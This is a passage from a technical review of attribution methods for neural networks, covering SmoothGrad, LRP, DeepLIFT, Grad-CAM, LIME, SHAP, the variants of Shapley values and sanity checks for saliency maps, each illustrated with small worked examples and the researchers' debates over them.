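M is the gradient map and n is the number of noisy copies. Noise of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range worked best, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference, so a map takes about 50 backward passes.

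The causal statement is about the average effect of a tiny change across noisy versions of the image. Sarpong and Commey note that this average is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the model, so it describes a slightly different function from the one in use. It also doesn't fix saturation in f, because averaging 1 − x₂ over noise centred on x₂ = 1 still gives 0. Some versions take absolute values before averaging, so the result is no longer the gradient of the blurred model. With noise of standard deviation 0.15, each feature of f would then score about 0.12, which would reflect only the size of the noise.

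The noise can also push pixels outside their valid range. At (1, 1), half of each feature's noisy values exceed 1, which no picture could produce. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that such samples add more noise, and estimates that they make up as much as 12.62% of the samples in a simple experiment.

Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because they had no correct map to compare them with. Across 200 random images, they found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those from plain or integrated gradients, by which they meant that the highlights fell on the object and not the background. This test favours a method that highlights objects even when the network relies on the background.

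### Sharing out the score layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), presented by Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, aims to divide a classifier's score among the pixels so that positive shares mark evidence for the class and negative shares mark evidence against it. The output unit starts with relevance equal to the score. Each unit then distributes its relevance over the units that feed it, layer by layer, down to the pixels. The conservation rule requires the total relevance to stay the same from layer to layer.

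In the basic version, unit i receives from unit k a share proportional to what it contributed in the forward pass:

share of i = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

R is relevance, a is activation and w is weight. One forward and one backward pass are enough. But many other ways of sharing also conserve the total, and Bach and colleagues state plainly that conservation alone guarantees neither a unique answer nor a meaningful one. In the widely used αβ rule, which *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) sets out, α scales the shares of positive contributions and β those of negative contributions, with α − β = 1. Take a unit with relevance 2 and two inputs that contributed 3 and −1:

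| Rule | Share of first input | Share of second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The last rule removes the evidence against the class from the map. The proportional rule's weakness is that the shares become very large when the contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions were 3 and −2.9, they would add up to only 0.1, and the shares would jump to 60 and −58. Practical versions therefore add a small constant to the denominator.

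The proportional rule doesn't deal with saturation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) reports that the rule, apart from such adjustments, is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input, up to a scaling factor. The paper illustrates saturation with a small network that matches f whenever the features are 0 or 1. The network has one hidden unit, h = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), and outputs 1 − h. At (1, 1) the hidden unit is off, so the gradient is 0 for both inputs.

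DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, which serves as the baseline. The contributions it assigns must add up to the difference in output. The simplest version, the Rescale rule, divides the change in each unit's activation by the change in its summed input z, then uses these ratios in place of derivatives in a single backward pass.

With reference (0, 0), the hidden unit's sum falls from 1 to −1 and its activation falls from 1 to 0. The ratio of the change in activation to the change in the sum is −1/−2 = ½. The weights from each input to the hidden unit and from the hidden unit to the output are all −1, and each input rises by 1 from its reference value, so each feature's score is (−1) × ½ × (−1) × 1 = ½. DeepLIFT gives the same scores as integrated gradients with a fraction of the computation.

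The agreement doesn't always hold. Sundararajan and colleagues describe two networks that give the same output for every input:

first network = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

second network = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

At (3, 1) with reference (0, 0), both outputs rise from 0 to 1. The Rescale rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both. (This example contradicts one of Sarpong and Commey's tables, which lists the Rescale rule as independent of how a network is built.) *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives the usual objection to scores that differ in this way, which is that they may carry information about the architecture. The objection is decisive for claims about how outputs depend on inputs. It matters less if the question is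 how a particular network reaches its output, since two networks can compute the same function by different steps, but DeepLIFT's input scores don't describe those steps either.

Shrikumar and colleagues offer a second DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative changes separately. They tested it on simulated DNA in which a positive label required two short patterns, linked to the proteins GATA1 and TAL1. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave a clear TAL1 pattern a score of zero or less, but RevealCancel never did. On handwritten digits, integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input at finding pixels whose removal turned one digit into another, so saturation was probably rare in that network.

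Conservation fails in the transformers behind today's language models because the input affects both how much information attention heads move and how a separate step rescales activations by their own average and spread. A common solution is to freeze the attention pattern and the scaling at the values they took for that input. The resulting scores omit any influence a word has by redirecting attention.

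*Playing the Network Backward* proves that the gradient and the αβ family of rules are outcomes of two-player games played backwards through the network. Researchers can adjust the games' settings to produce new maps. On ViT-B/16, an image transformer, one new variant located objects better than every method it was compared with. This variant froze the attention pattern, and its localisation score fell from 0.711 to 0.624 when the researchers let the gradient flow through the attention block instead. Leaving out a real route from input to output therefore improved the score, so localisation is a poor measure of how fully a map accounts for the output.

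### Grad-CAM

Pixel-level maps often look almost the same for different classes. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, some earlier methods highlighted both animals whichever one the user asked about. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) moved the calculation to the last convolutional layer, where units respond to larger patterns but still have a position in the image. Units in this layer that share the same weights form a channel.

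Grad-CAM first computes the gradient of the class score y with respect to every activation in the layer. It averages these gradients over all positions to get one weight per channel, adds up the channels with those weights, and sets negative totals to zero:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Aᵏ is the grid of activations for channel k, and Z is the number of positions in that grid. In the network VGG-16, the grid is 14 by 14, so the program stretches the result to the size of the photograph. Computing the result takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

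The weight has an exact causal meaning. Raising channel k by the same tiny amount ε at every position would change the score by ε × Z × αₖ. The map applies this average to each position separately, so it can miss positions that matter. Suppose the score is a channel's activation at one position minus its activation at another. The gradients are +1 and −1, so their average is 0 and the map is blank, although both positions determine the score. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant, HiResCAM, that avoids this by multiplying each activation by its own gradient. Both methods stretch the grid over the image, which assumes that a unit depends on the pixels directly beneath it, but units in deep layers depend on much larger areas.

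Adding Grad-CAM to guided backpropagation, a method that discards negative signals on the backward pass, produces maps that separate classes better. Selvaraju and colleagues asked 43 people which of two objects a map showed. Participants answered correctly 61% of the time with the combined method and 44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone. To test faithfulness, the researchers covered patches of 2,510 images and measured how the score changed. Grad-CAM's rankings had a correlation of 0.254 with these effects, which is weak but higher than the 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

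In another test, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The maps for cat and dog still highlighted the animals. They count this as robustness, but it also means that a network can produce a sensible-looking map for a class while giving that class a probability near zero.

### The choices behind each map

Sarpong and Commey trace the differences between attribution methods to five choices: what counts as a missing feature, which reference to use, which path to follow, how to perturb the input and which quantity to conserve. They argue that every method makes at least one of these choices and that researchers should report their choices with every map. The table applies this analysis to the methods above, using f as the example.

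| Method | Choices behind the scores | Scores at (1, 1) | Causal statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Signed or absolute values | 0, 0 | Effect of a tiny change to one feature at this input |
| Integrated gradients | Baseline, path, number of steps | ½, ½ from (0, 0); 0, 0 from (0, 1) | Average effect of tiny changes along the path, times the feature's total change |
| SmoothGrad | Amount and type of noise | 0, 0 | Average effect of a tiny change over noisy copies |
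| LRP | Sharing rule for each layer | 0, 0 with the proportional rule | None in general for a single score |
| DeepLIFT | Reference, rule for each unit | ½, ½ from (0, 0) in the small network | The total is the effect of replacing the whole reference; single scores depend on the wiring |
| Grad-CAM | Layer, averaging over positions | Needs a convolutional layer | Effect of a tiny, uniform change to one channel |

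Sarpong and Commey call all gradient-based scores associational and say they become causal only with assumptions about how the data arose. This is true of claims about the world but too strong for claims about the network, because the gradient correctly predicts how the output changes under any small enough intervention on the input.

Before making any of the five choices, a user has to decide which number to explain. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example in which two features are added and passed through the logistic function, with a reference of (0, 0), which gives a reference output of 0.5. At (50, 0) the output is almost exactly 1, and DeepLIFT gives the first feature a score of 0.5. At (100, 100) the output is still almost 1, but the same difference from the reference output is split between the two features, so the first feature's score falls to 0.25 although its value has doubled.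 They therefore explain the sum before the logistic function is applied, because the first feature's score would then rise from 50 to 100.

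## What do perturbation and Shapley methods compute?

Perturbation methods change part of an input, run the model again and compare the outputs. They don't need gradients, so they work on models that have none, such as decision trees, and on commercial systems whose weights are secret. They can also test changes too large for a gradient to measure, such as covering a pedestrian's legs. But a network needs a value for every input, so these methods have to replace a feature with something else rather than just remove it.

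The simplest method is occlusion. A program covers one patch of a photograph, often with a grey square, records how far the score drops, then uncovers the patch and moves on to the next. Each result is the exact effect of one intervention:

occlusion score of i = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced)

For the pedestrian function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with 0 as the replacement value, occlusion gives both features a score of 0, because either feature alone keeps the output at 1. Hiding the whole person with a larger patch would give a score of 1, so the result depends on patch size.

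For the product x₁x₂, which needs both features, occlusion gives each feature a score of 1, because covering either one reduces the output from 1 to 0. The scores add up to 2, but the output differs from the baseline by only 1, so occlusion lacks completeness. However, it distinguishes a detector that responds to either feature from one that needs both, which integrated gradients could not do.

### LIME

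Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed hiding many random combinations of features and summarising the results with a simple model. Their method, LIME, first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes thousands of copies with random selections of parts missing (greyed out, in a photograph) and runs the model on each copy. Finally, it fits a linear model g to the outputs:

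g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₘzₘ

Each z is 1 if that part is present and 0 if it is hidden, and the φs are the scores. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit, with a copy at distance D weighted by exp(−D²/σ²), where the user chooses the width σ. LIME limits the number of parts with non-zero scores to keep the explanation short, and Ribeiro and colleagues allowed ten for photographs. Explaining one image took about ten minutes with a large network of the time.

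LIME's scores can depend heavily on the width σ. Suppose LIME tries each of the four combinations of legs and head-and-shoulders once, and D² is the number of hidden features. If hiding one feature multiplies a copy's weight by w, hiding both multiplies it by w². The weighted regression for f at (1, 1) then gives each feature a score of w/(1 + w). When σ is very large, w is close to 1 and both scores are close to the ½ that integrated gradients gives. When w is 0.1, both scores are about 0.09, and as σ shrinks toward 0 they approach 0, as with occlusion.

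A LIME score therefore describes an average over many interventions, with weights that the user chose. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear model if the network is strongly non-linear even near the input, although users can measure how well g fits the sampled outputs. They also note that the chosen parts may be unable to express the reason for an output. For example, a list of present and absent patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro".

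### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. Imagine that the participants join one at a time, and credit each with the amount by which the proceeds rise when they arrive. Since this amount depends on who is already there, the Shapley value averages it over every possible order of arrival. To explain a model, researchers treat the features as participants and let v(S) stand for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. With n features, the score of feature i is:

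φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

For f with baseline (0, 0), there are two orders. If the legs are added first, they raise the output from 0 to 1 and the head and shoulders add nothing. In the opposite order, the head and shoulders get all the credit. The averages are ½ and ½. The product x₁x₂ also gives ½ and ½, because whichever input is added second gets all the credit. Shapley values thus restore completeness, but unlike occlusion they don't distinguish f from the product. They agree with integrated gradients for both functions, though not in general. For x₁x₂² at (1, 1), Shapley values are still ½ and ½, while integrated gradients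 give ⅓ and ⅔.

Shapley values owe much of their appeal to a uniqueness theorem. They are the only scores that satisfy four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to v(all features) − v(no features). This is completeness under another name.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- **Null player:** a feature that adds nothing to any set gets 0.
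- **Linearity:** if v is a weighted sum of two other value functions, each feature's score is the same weighted sum of its scores for those two.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used an equivalent result as the basis for SHAP, now among the most popular tools for explaining models. Their version includes a property called consistency: if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every set as before, its score must not fall. They also showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if a particular formula replaces the user's choice of weights. A copy with k of M parts present gets the weight

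(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts from M. The weight is infinite when all the parts or none of them are present, so the fitted model has to match the real one exactly at those two points. LIME with equal weights also gives ½ and ½ for f, but its constant φ₀ is ¼, so it predicts 1¼ for an input whose output is 1. Under the new weights φ₀ is 0 and the prediction is correct.

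### What "removing" a feature means

The uniqueness theorem takes v as given and doesn't specify how to get it from a model. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists several ways, which can give very different scores for the same output. The simplest uses a single baseline, as in the calculation for f. Two others average over data.

The interventional version sets the features in S to their values in the input and draws the remaining features from the data, without regard to the values in S. The conditional version averages only over cases in the data that match the input on S:

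interventional: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional formula. Conditional averages are hard to compute, so they suggested an approximation that treats the features as independent, which amounts to using the interventional formula.

The two versions give different results when features are correlated. We can again use the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and data in which x₂ always equals x₁, with both equal to 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The input is (1, 1).

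| Features present | v, interventional | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | ½ | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Only the row for x₂ differs, because setting x₂ to 1 leaves x₁ alone, whereas selecting cases with x₂ = 1 also selects x₁ = 1. Averaging over the two orders gives:

interventional: φ₁ = ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − ½) = ½ and φ₂ = ½(½ − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

conditional: φ₁ = ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼ and φ₂ = ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼

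Both pairs add up to ½, the difference between this output and the average one. But the conditional version gives half the credit to a feature that the model ignores. Such a feature can get credit even when the correlation is imperfect. In an example from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), x₂ matches x₁ with probability p. If p is 0.9, the conditional scores at (1, 1) are 0.3 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂.

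Janzing and colleagues explain that this doesn't break the null-player axiom, though it seems to, because the axiom concerns v, and adding x₂ to the coalition changes the conditional v. Users, however, care about whether f depends on x₂.

### The dispute over the two versions

Janzing and colleagues regard the interventional version as correct and the definition of SHAP as a mistake, because they argue that an explanation of an algorithm should describe what happens when someone changes its inputs. In their view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation was therefore better than the quantity it approximated. They wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately.

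Sundararajan and Najmi reached a similar view of the conditional version with a different argument. They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten available features, yet the conditional scores for the other seven were not zero. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten scores identical for each patient. With the noise, no two patients share a value for any feature, so fixing any one feature identifies the patient, and the first feature fixed gets all the credit. Smoothing the data reduces the problem, but nobody knows how much smoothing to use.

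Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single baseline, for which they prove a separate uniqueness result, but this brings back the problem of choosing one. For f at (1, 1), the baseline (0, 1) gives both inputs a Shapley value of 0, the same scores that integrated gradients gave. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that if the baseline is an average person, anyone of average height and weight gets a score of zero for both, however heavily the model relies on them.

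*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) argues that each version suits a different purpose. Its first case is a bank customer who wants to know how to get a loan. The researchers trained a linear classifier on real loans, ranked each applicant's features by score, and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, starting from the top. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model the interventional score is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how far the output moves when someone sets the feature to its average.

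Their second case is a biologist who cares about genes rather than any particular model. Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a type of linear model that tends to put weight on one gene in a correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it gave credit to genes that the model had left out. However, the interventional scores also spread across correlated genes when the model was trained to spread its weights over them, so the conditional version is not the only way to get this benefit.

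Another experiment shows why an auditor might want both scores. Chen and colleagues predicted mortality from four features, including waist circumference but not body mass index (BMI). BMI had an interventional score of zero but a nonzero conditional score. If the omitted feature had been race, the auditor could have used the conditional score to detect that other features were acting as proxies for it.

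Janzing and colleagues have the better argument about the causal link between a feature and a network's output. A conditional score measures how much an observer's expectation of the output changes on learning a feature's value, which is an association. Interventional scores average the effects of real changes to the model's inputs, so Sani and colleagues are right about conditional scores but wrong to describe feature-importance measures in general as purely associational.

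### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues object in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) that interventional scores ignore how features affect one another in the world. They use the formula with do(X_S = x_S), but apply the intervention to the real features instead of the model's inputs. Setting the season to winter then also lowers the temperature.

In their example, a model predicts bike rentals from temperature and ignores the season. Suppose that it predicts 10 extra rentals for each degree above the yearly average of 12°C, and that the average is 4°C in winter and 14°C in autumn. On a day at 13°C, the prediction is 10 rentals above average in either season. The interventional scores are also the same in both, 0 for season and +10 for temperature. The causal scores differ:

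| Day at 13°C | Season | Temperature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | −40 | +50 | +10 |
| Autumn | +10 | 0 | +10 |

Knowing only that it is winter would put the prediction 80 below average, and the mild weather then raises it above average. Heskes and colleagues argue that people explain events this way, by comparing them with what is normal in the circumstances.

Causal Shapley values require someone to supply a causal graph, because data alone don't determine them. Heskes and colleagues describe a second model that predicts hotel bookings from the season and doesn't use temperature. The correlation between the two features can be the same as in the first model, so conditional scores can't distinguish the two cases. But changing the temperature doesn't change the season, so temperature now gets a causal score of 0, whereas season got half of the indirect effect in the first model.

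Some variants give scores that can change when a causal link is declared between inputs, even if the link has no effect. Asymmetric Shapley values, for example, average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. For a network that computes the exclusive-or of two independent inputs, the scores are ¼ and ¼ when the output is 1. If the first input is declared to precede the second but have no influence on it, the scores become 0 and ½.

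Causal Shapley values therefore describe the model and the world together. This helps someone deciding what to change in the world, but a large score for season doesn't mean that the network uses season. For images, the causal scores may differ little from the interventional ones. The two are equal when features share causes but don't act on one another, which is mostly true of pixels.

### Unrealistic inputs and hidden bias

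The interventional version needs the model's output on inputs that may never occur. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) gives the example of teenage grandmothers, which a program can create by combining one person's age with another's family. LIME's greyed-out patches are similarly unrealistic. *Rational Shapley Values* suggests that such inputs may not be a problem if the aim is only to map the model's decision boundary, and that regulators may even want to know how a model handles them.

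Impossible inputs can decide the scores. In the data where x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ give the same output for every real case. They differ only on the impossible inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0). Yet at (1, 1), the interventional scores for x₁ and x₂ are ½ and 0 under the first model, and 0 and ½ under the second. If x₁ recorded a person's race and x₂ something harmless, a company could replace the first model with the second and shift all the credit from race to the harmless feature without changing any real decision.

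Slack, Hilgard and colleagues turned this weakness into an attack in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019). They started with a biased classifier, such as one that judges people by race, and trained a second classifier to recognise the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. The combined system uses the biased classifier for inputs that look real and a harmless rule for the rest, so real people get biased decisions while the explanation draws largely on the harmless rule. One of their tests used COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. *SHLIME* (2025), which looks for a defence against such attacks, reproduces the results as counts of how often each feature ranked in the top three.

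The attack needs a dishonest developer, so it doesn't show that ordinary models produce misleading LIME and SHAP explanations in this way. But an auditor can't take an explanation that shows no bias as proof that an uncooperative supplier's model is fair. Conditional scores would resist the attack because they use only realistic inputs, but they must be estimated from limited data, and they credit features that the model ignores.

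### Irrelevant features with high scores

When features are independent, interventional and conditional Shapley values are the same. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) argues that they can mislead even then. The argument uses a logical notion of relevance, which *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) defines in full. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any member were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

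Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two features. The output is 1 whenever x₁ is 1. When x₁ is 0, the output is −½ if x₂ is 0 and 3/2 if x₂ is 1. All four inputs are equally likely, and the input to explain is (1, 1). Fixing x₁ guarantees the output, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant. The average output is ¾ with no features fixed, 1 with x₁ fixed and 5/4 with x₂ fixed:

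φ₁ = ½(1 − ¾) + ½(1 − 5/4) = 0

φ₂ = ½(5/4 − ¾) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼

The relevant feature scores 0 because it raises the average in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other. Létoffé and colleagues also construct examples with continuous functions, so the problem doesn't depend on sudden jumps in the output.

x₂ is "irrelevant" here only in a narrow sense, since the model does use it when x₁ is 0, and the score of ¼ reflects that. But someone who used these scores to decide how to change this output would pick the wrong feature. Switching x₂ to 0 leaves the output at 1, while switching x₁ to 0 changes it to 3/2. Occlusion gives −½ for x₁ and 0 for x₂, which is the right guide for single changes. There are also more general proofs that attribution scores can mislead about such changes, but this case can be checked by hand.

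Marques-Silva and Huang measured how common the problem is across all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.72% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. A single explanation covers one function and one input, and an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in about 10% of these combinations. An irrelevant feature ranked above all the others in only 0.16% of them. Such errors are therefore possible, but most of these functions look nothing like a trained model, so we can't use these percentages to estimate how often the errors occur in practice.

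Some researchers acknowledge SHAP's limitations but defend it by pointing to its "demonstrated effectiveness" and to discoveries in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues quote this defence and answer that popularity can't establish rigour. That's fair, but a useful discovery is still some evidence that a ranking was informative. Other researchers accept at least part of the criticism. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) calls the meaning of Shapley values as importance measures ambiguous, and *Shapley Revisited* (2025) derives other measures from them to address SHAP's theoretical drawbacks.

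The critics no longer reject Shapley's formula. In *The Explanation Game* (2025), they blame the choice of v and propose a replacement: v(S) is 1 if S is sufficient for the output and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, this gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP, a tool based on the new scores, with SHAP on 11 datasets. They measured how well the top-ranked features agreed on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement was 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers but 0 for a convolutional network that read handwritten digits. Such disagreement shows that the tools measure different things, but not which tool is more useful.

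The new v still depends on how a feature is removed. Checking sufficiency over every possible input is too slow for complex models, so nuSHAP checks a sample, which may be the training data. Suppose again that f = x₁, and that x₂ always equals x₁ in the training data. Over all possible inputs, only x₁ is sufficient by itself, so at (1, 1) x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. In the training data, the output is 1 whenever x₂ = 1, so x₂ also counts as sufficient and both scores become ½.

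## Do attribution maps reflect what the network has learned?

An attribution program will produce a map for any network, even one with random weights that has learned nothing. If that map looks much like the map for a trained network, it can't be showing what training added. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built two tests on this idea. ("Saliency map" is another name for the attribution map of an image.)

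### Random weights and random labels

For the first test, Adebayo and colleagues took the image classifier Inception v3 and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, working from the output towards the pixels. After each stage they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. They did the same with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

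Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the backward pass, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Maps that combine guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM also hardly changed, although this combination had helped people name the right object in the experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues.

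Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After several stages of randomization, their maps still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when the scores kept their signs, the correlation between the old and new rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline remains visible because both methods multiply gradients by the pixel's value or its distance from the baseline, so an object on a black background stands out whatever the weights are. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also blamed this multiplication in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, and found that the conclusions for images don't carry over directly to text.

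The second test kept the training procedure but shuffled the labels. A network can reach over 95% accuracy on its training set by memorising the shuffled labels, but it does no better than guessing on new images. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed again. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit, and the digit's shape remained clear in the integrated gradients maps.

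Adebayo and colleagues compared the unresponsive methods to an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training. They also showed how a network with random weights can produce such a map. Their example network applies a single 3 × 3 filter, passes the results through rectified linear units, and adds up the activations. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are on. In a uniform area, the units are all on or all off, so the pixels there share a gradient. At an edge, the pattern of units differs, so the edge shows up in the map.

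The division between methods that pass and methods that fail is less clear on one of the measures used, which compares how alike two pictures look patch by patch. On that measure, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that the maps for a trained network and a random network can match even when the trained network's map is correct. For example, a picture of a handwritten digit usually contains nothing else, so a correct map for the trained network would highlight the digit. A map for a random network might do so too, because even random filters can respond more to strokes than to empty background. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the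 researchers test it on.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to attend to something a random one would not pick out. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each picture. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, each with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation now gave different maps for trained and random networks, and it highlighted whichever object the network had learned to name. The evidence is a set of example maps, with no count of how often they were right, but it shows that guided backpropagation does not ignore the weights altogether.

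That does little to support the method in ordinary use, though. Someone who wants to explain a bird classifier typically has a photograph of one bird near the centre. In Adebayo and colleagues' test on such a photograph, guided backpropagation drew nearly the same picture for the trained network and for its copy with random weights, so the picture is little evidence of what the network learned.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two kinds of test. In 1,000 photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches one after another with blurred copies and recorded how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Randomisation tests had favoured the gradient-based methods.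 (Five of the six researchers had helped to develop LRP.)

Binder and colleagues traced the conflict to two flaws in the randomisation test. One is that a method that returned pure noise would get an excellent score, because the similarity index depends on how two maps vary together and is close to zero for unrelated maps. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may account for part of their success on the test.

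The other flaw is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, random weights above them can't make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential even when the weights above them are random. Suppose a unit with random weights receives equal numbers of strong and weak activations, and the strong ones are at least ten times as large. By a theorem in the paper, if the strong ones raise the unit's sum, the chance that the weak ones raise it by more is at most about 3%. Some networks also have connections that carry activations past a layer unchanged. In one such network, randomising a single layer left the output scores strongly related to the originals, so a faithful map shouldn't have changed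 much either.

These flaws affect how much a map should change, not whether it should change. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check that a map depends on the weights, but reject it as a way to rank the methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the ranking. Their first version randomises from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image, to remove the advantage of noisy methods. The largest gap in similarity between methods narrowed only slightly, from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Their second version randomises all the weights and measures whether the map becomes more complex:

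score = (H(random network) − H(trained network)) / H(trained network)

H is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values. It is low when most pixels have nearly the same score and high when the scores spread over many values. This version placed guided backpropagation above the plain gradient, reversing the order from 2018, but no method came first on every task. In some settings, a map of random numbers ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP, which casts doubt on the ranking as a measure of faithfulness. The histogram also ignores position, so a map that moved from one object to another but kept the same mix of values would score 0.

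Hedström and colleagues rated the reliability of the tests on a scale from 0 to 1. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 in different settings, and the second version scored between 0.55 and 0.74. The maps from all the attribution methods they examined, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree when the weights changed.

Neither the 2018 ranking nor the claim that some of these methods are independent of the model has held up. But no reply has refuted the warning against judging maps by eye, since a map can trace an object neatly without reflecting anything the network learned in training.

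Researchers still use the test, now mostly as the yes-or-no check that Binder and colleagues recommend. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method whose maps resemble the output of an edge detector. On 100 photographs, its maps for trained and fully random networks had a correlation of 0.278, and the regions they selected overlapped by only about 4%. The method is therefore unlikely to be merely finding edges, but a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. A small change to a method can also be enough for it to pass. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), gradient times input and LRP pass once they are modified to compare the gradients for all labels instead of using only the chosen one.

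### A shift that the network cancels

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed the data and kept the weights. Suppose that black pixels have the value 0 and white pixels the value 1, and somebody subtracts 1 from every pixel. If m is the shift, adjusting the biases in the first layer cancels it exactly:

new bias = old bias − w·m

Shifting every input by a constant and adjusting the first layer's biases to compensate leaves every activation, output and gradient unchanged. For example, take a unit with one weight of 2 and a bias of 0, which receives a white pixel with a value of 1. Its sum is 2 × 1 + 0 = 2. After the shift, the pixel is 0 and the bias is 2, so the sum is still 2 × 0 + 2 = 2. But gradient times input scores the pixel 2 before the shift and 0 after it.

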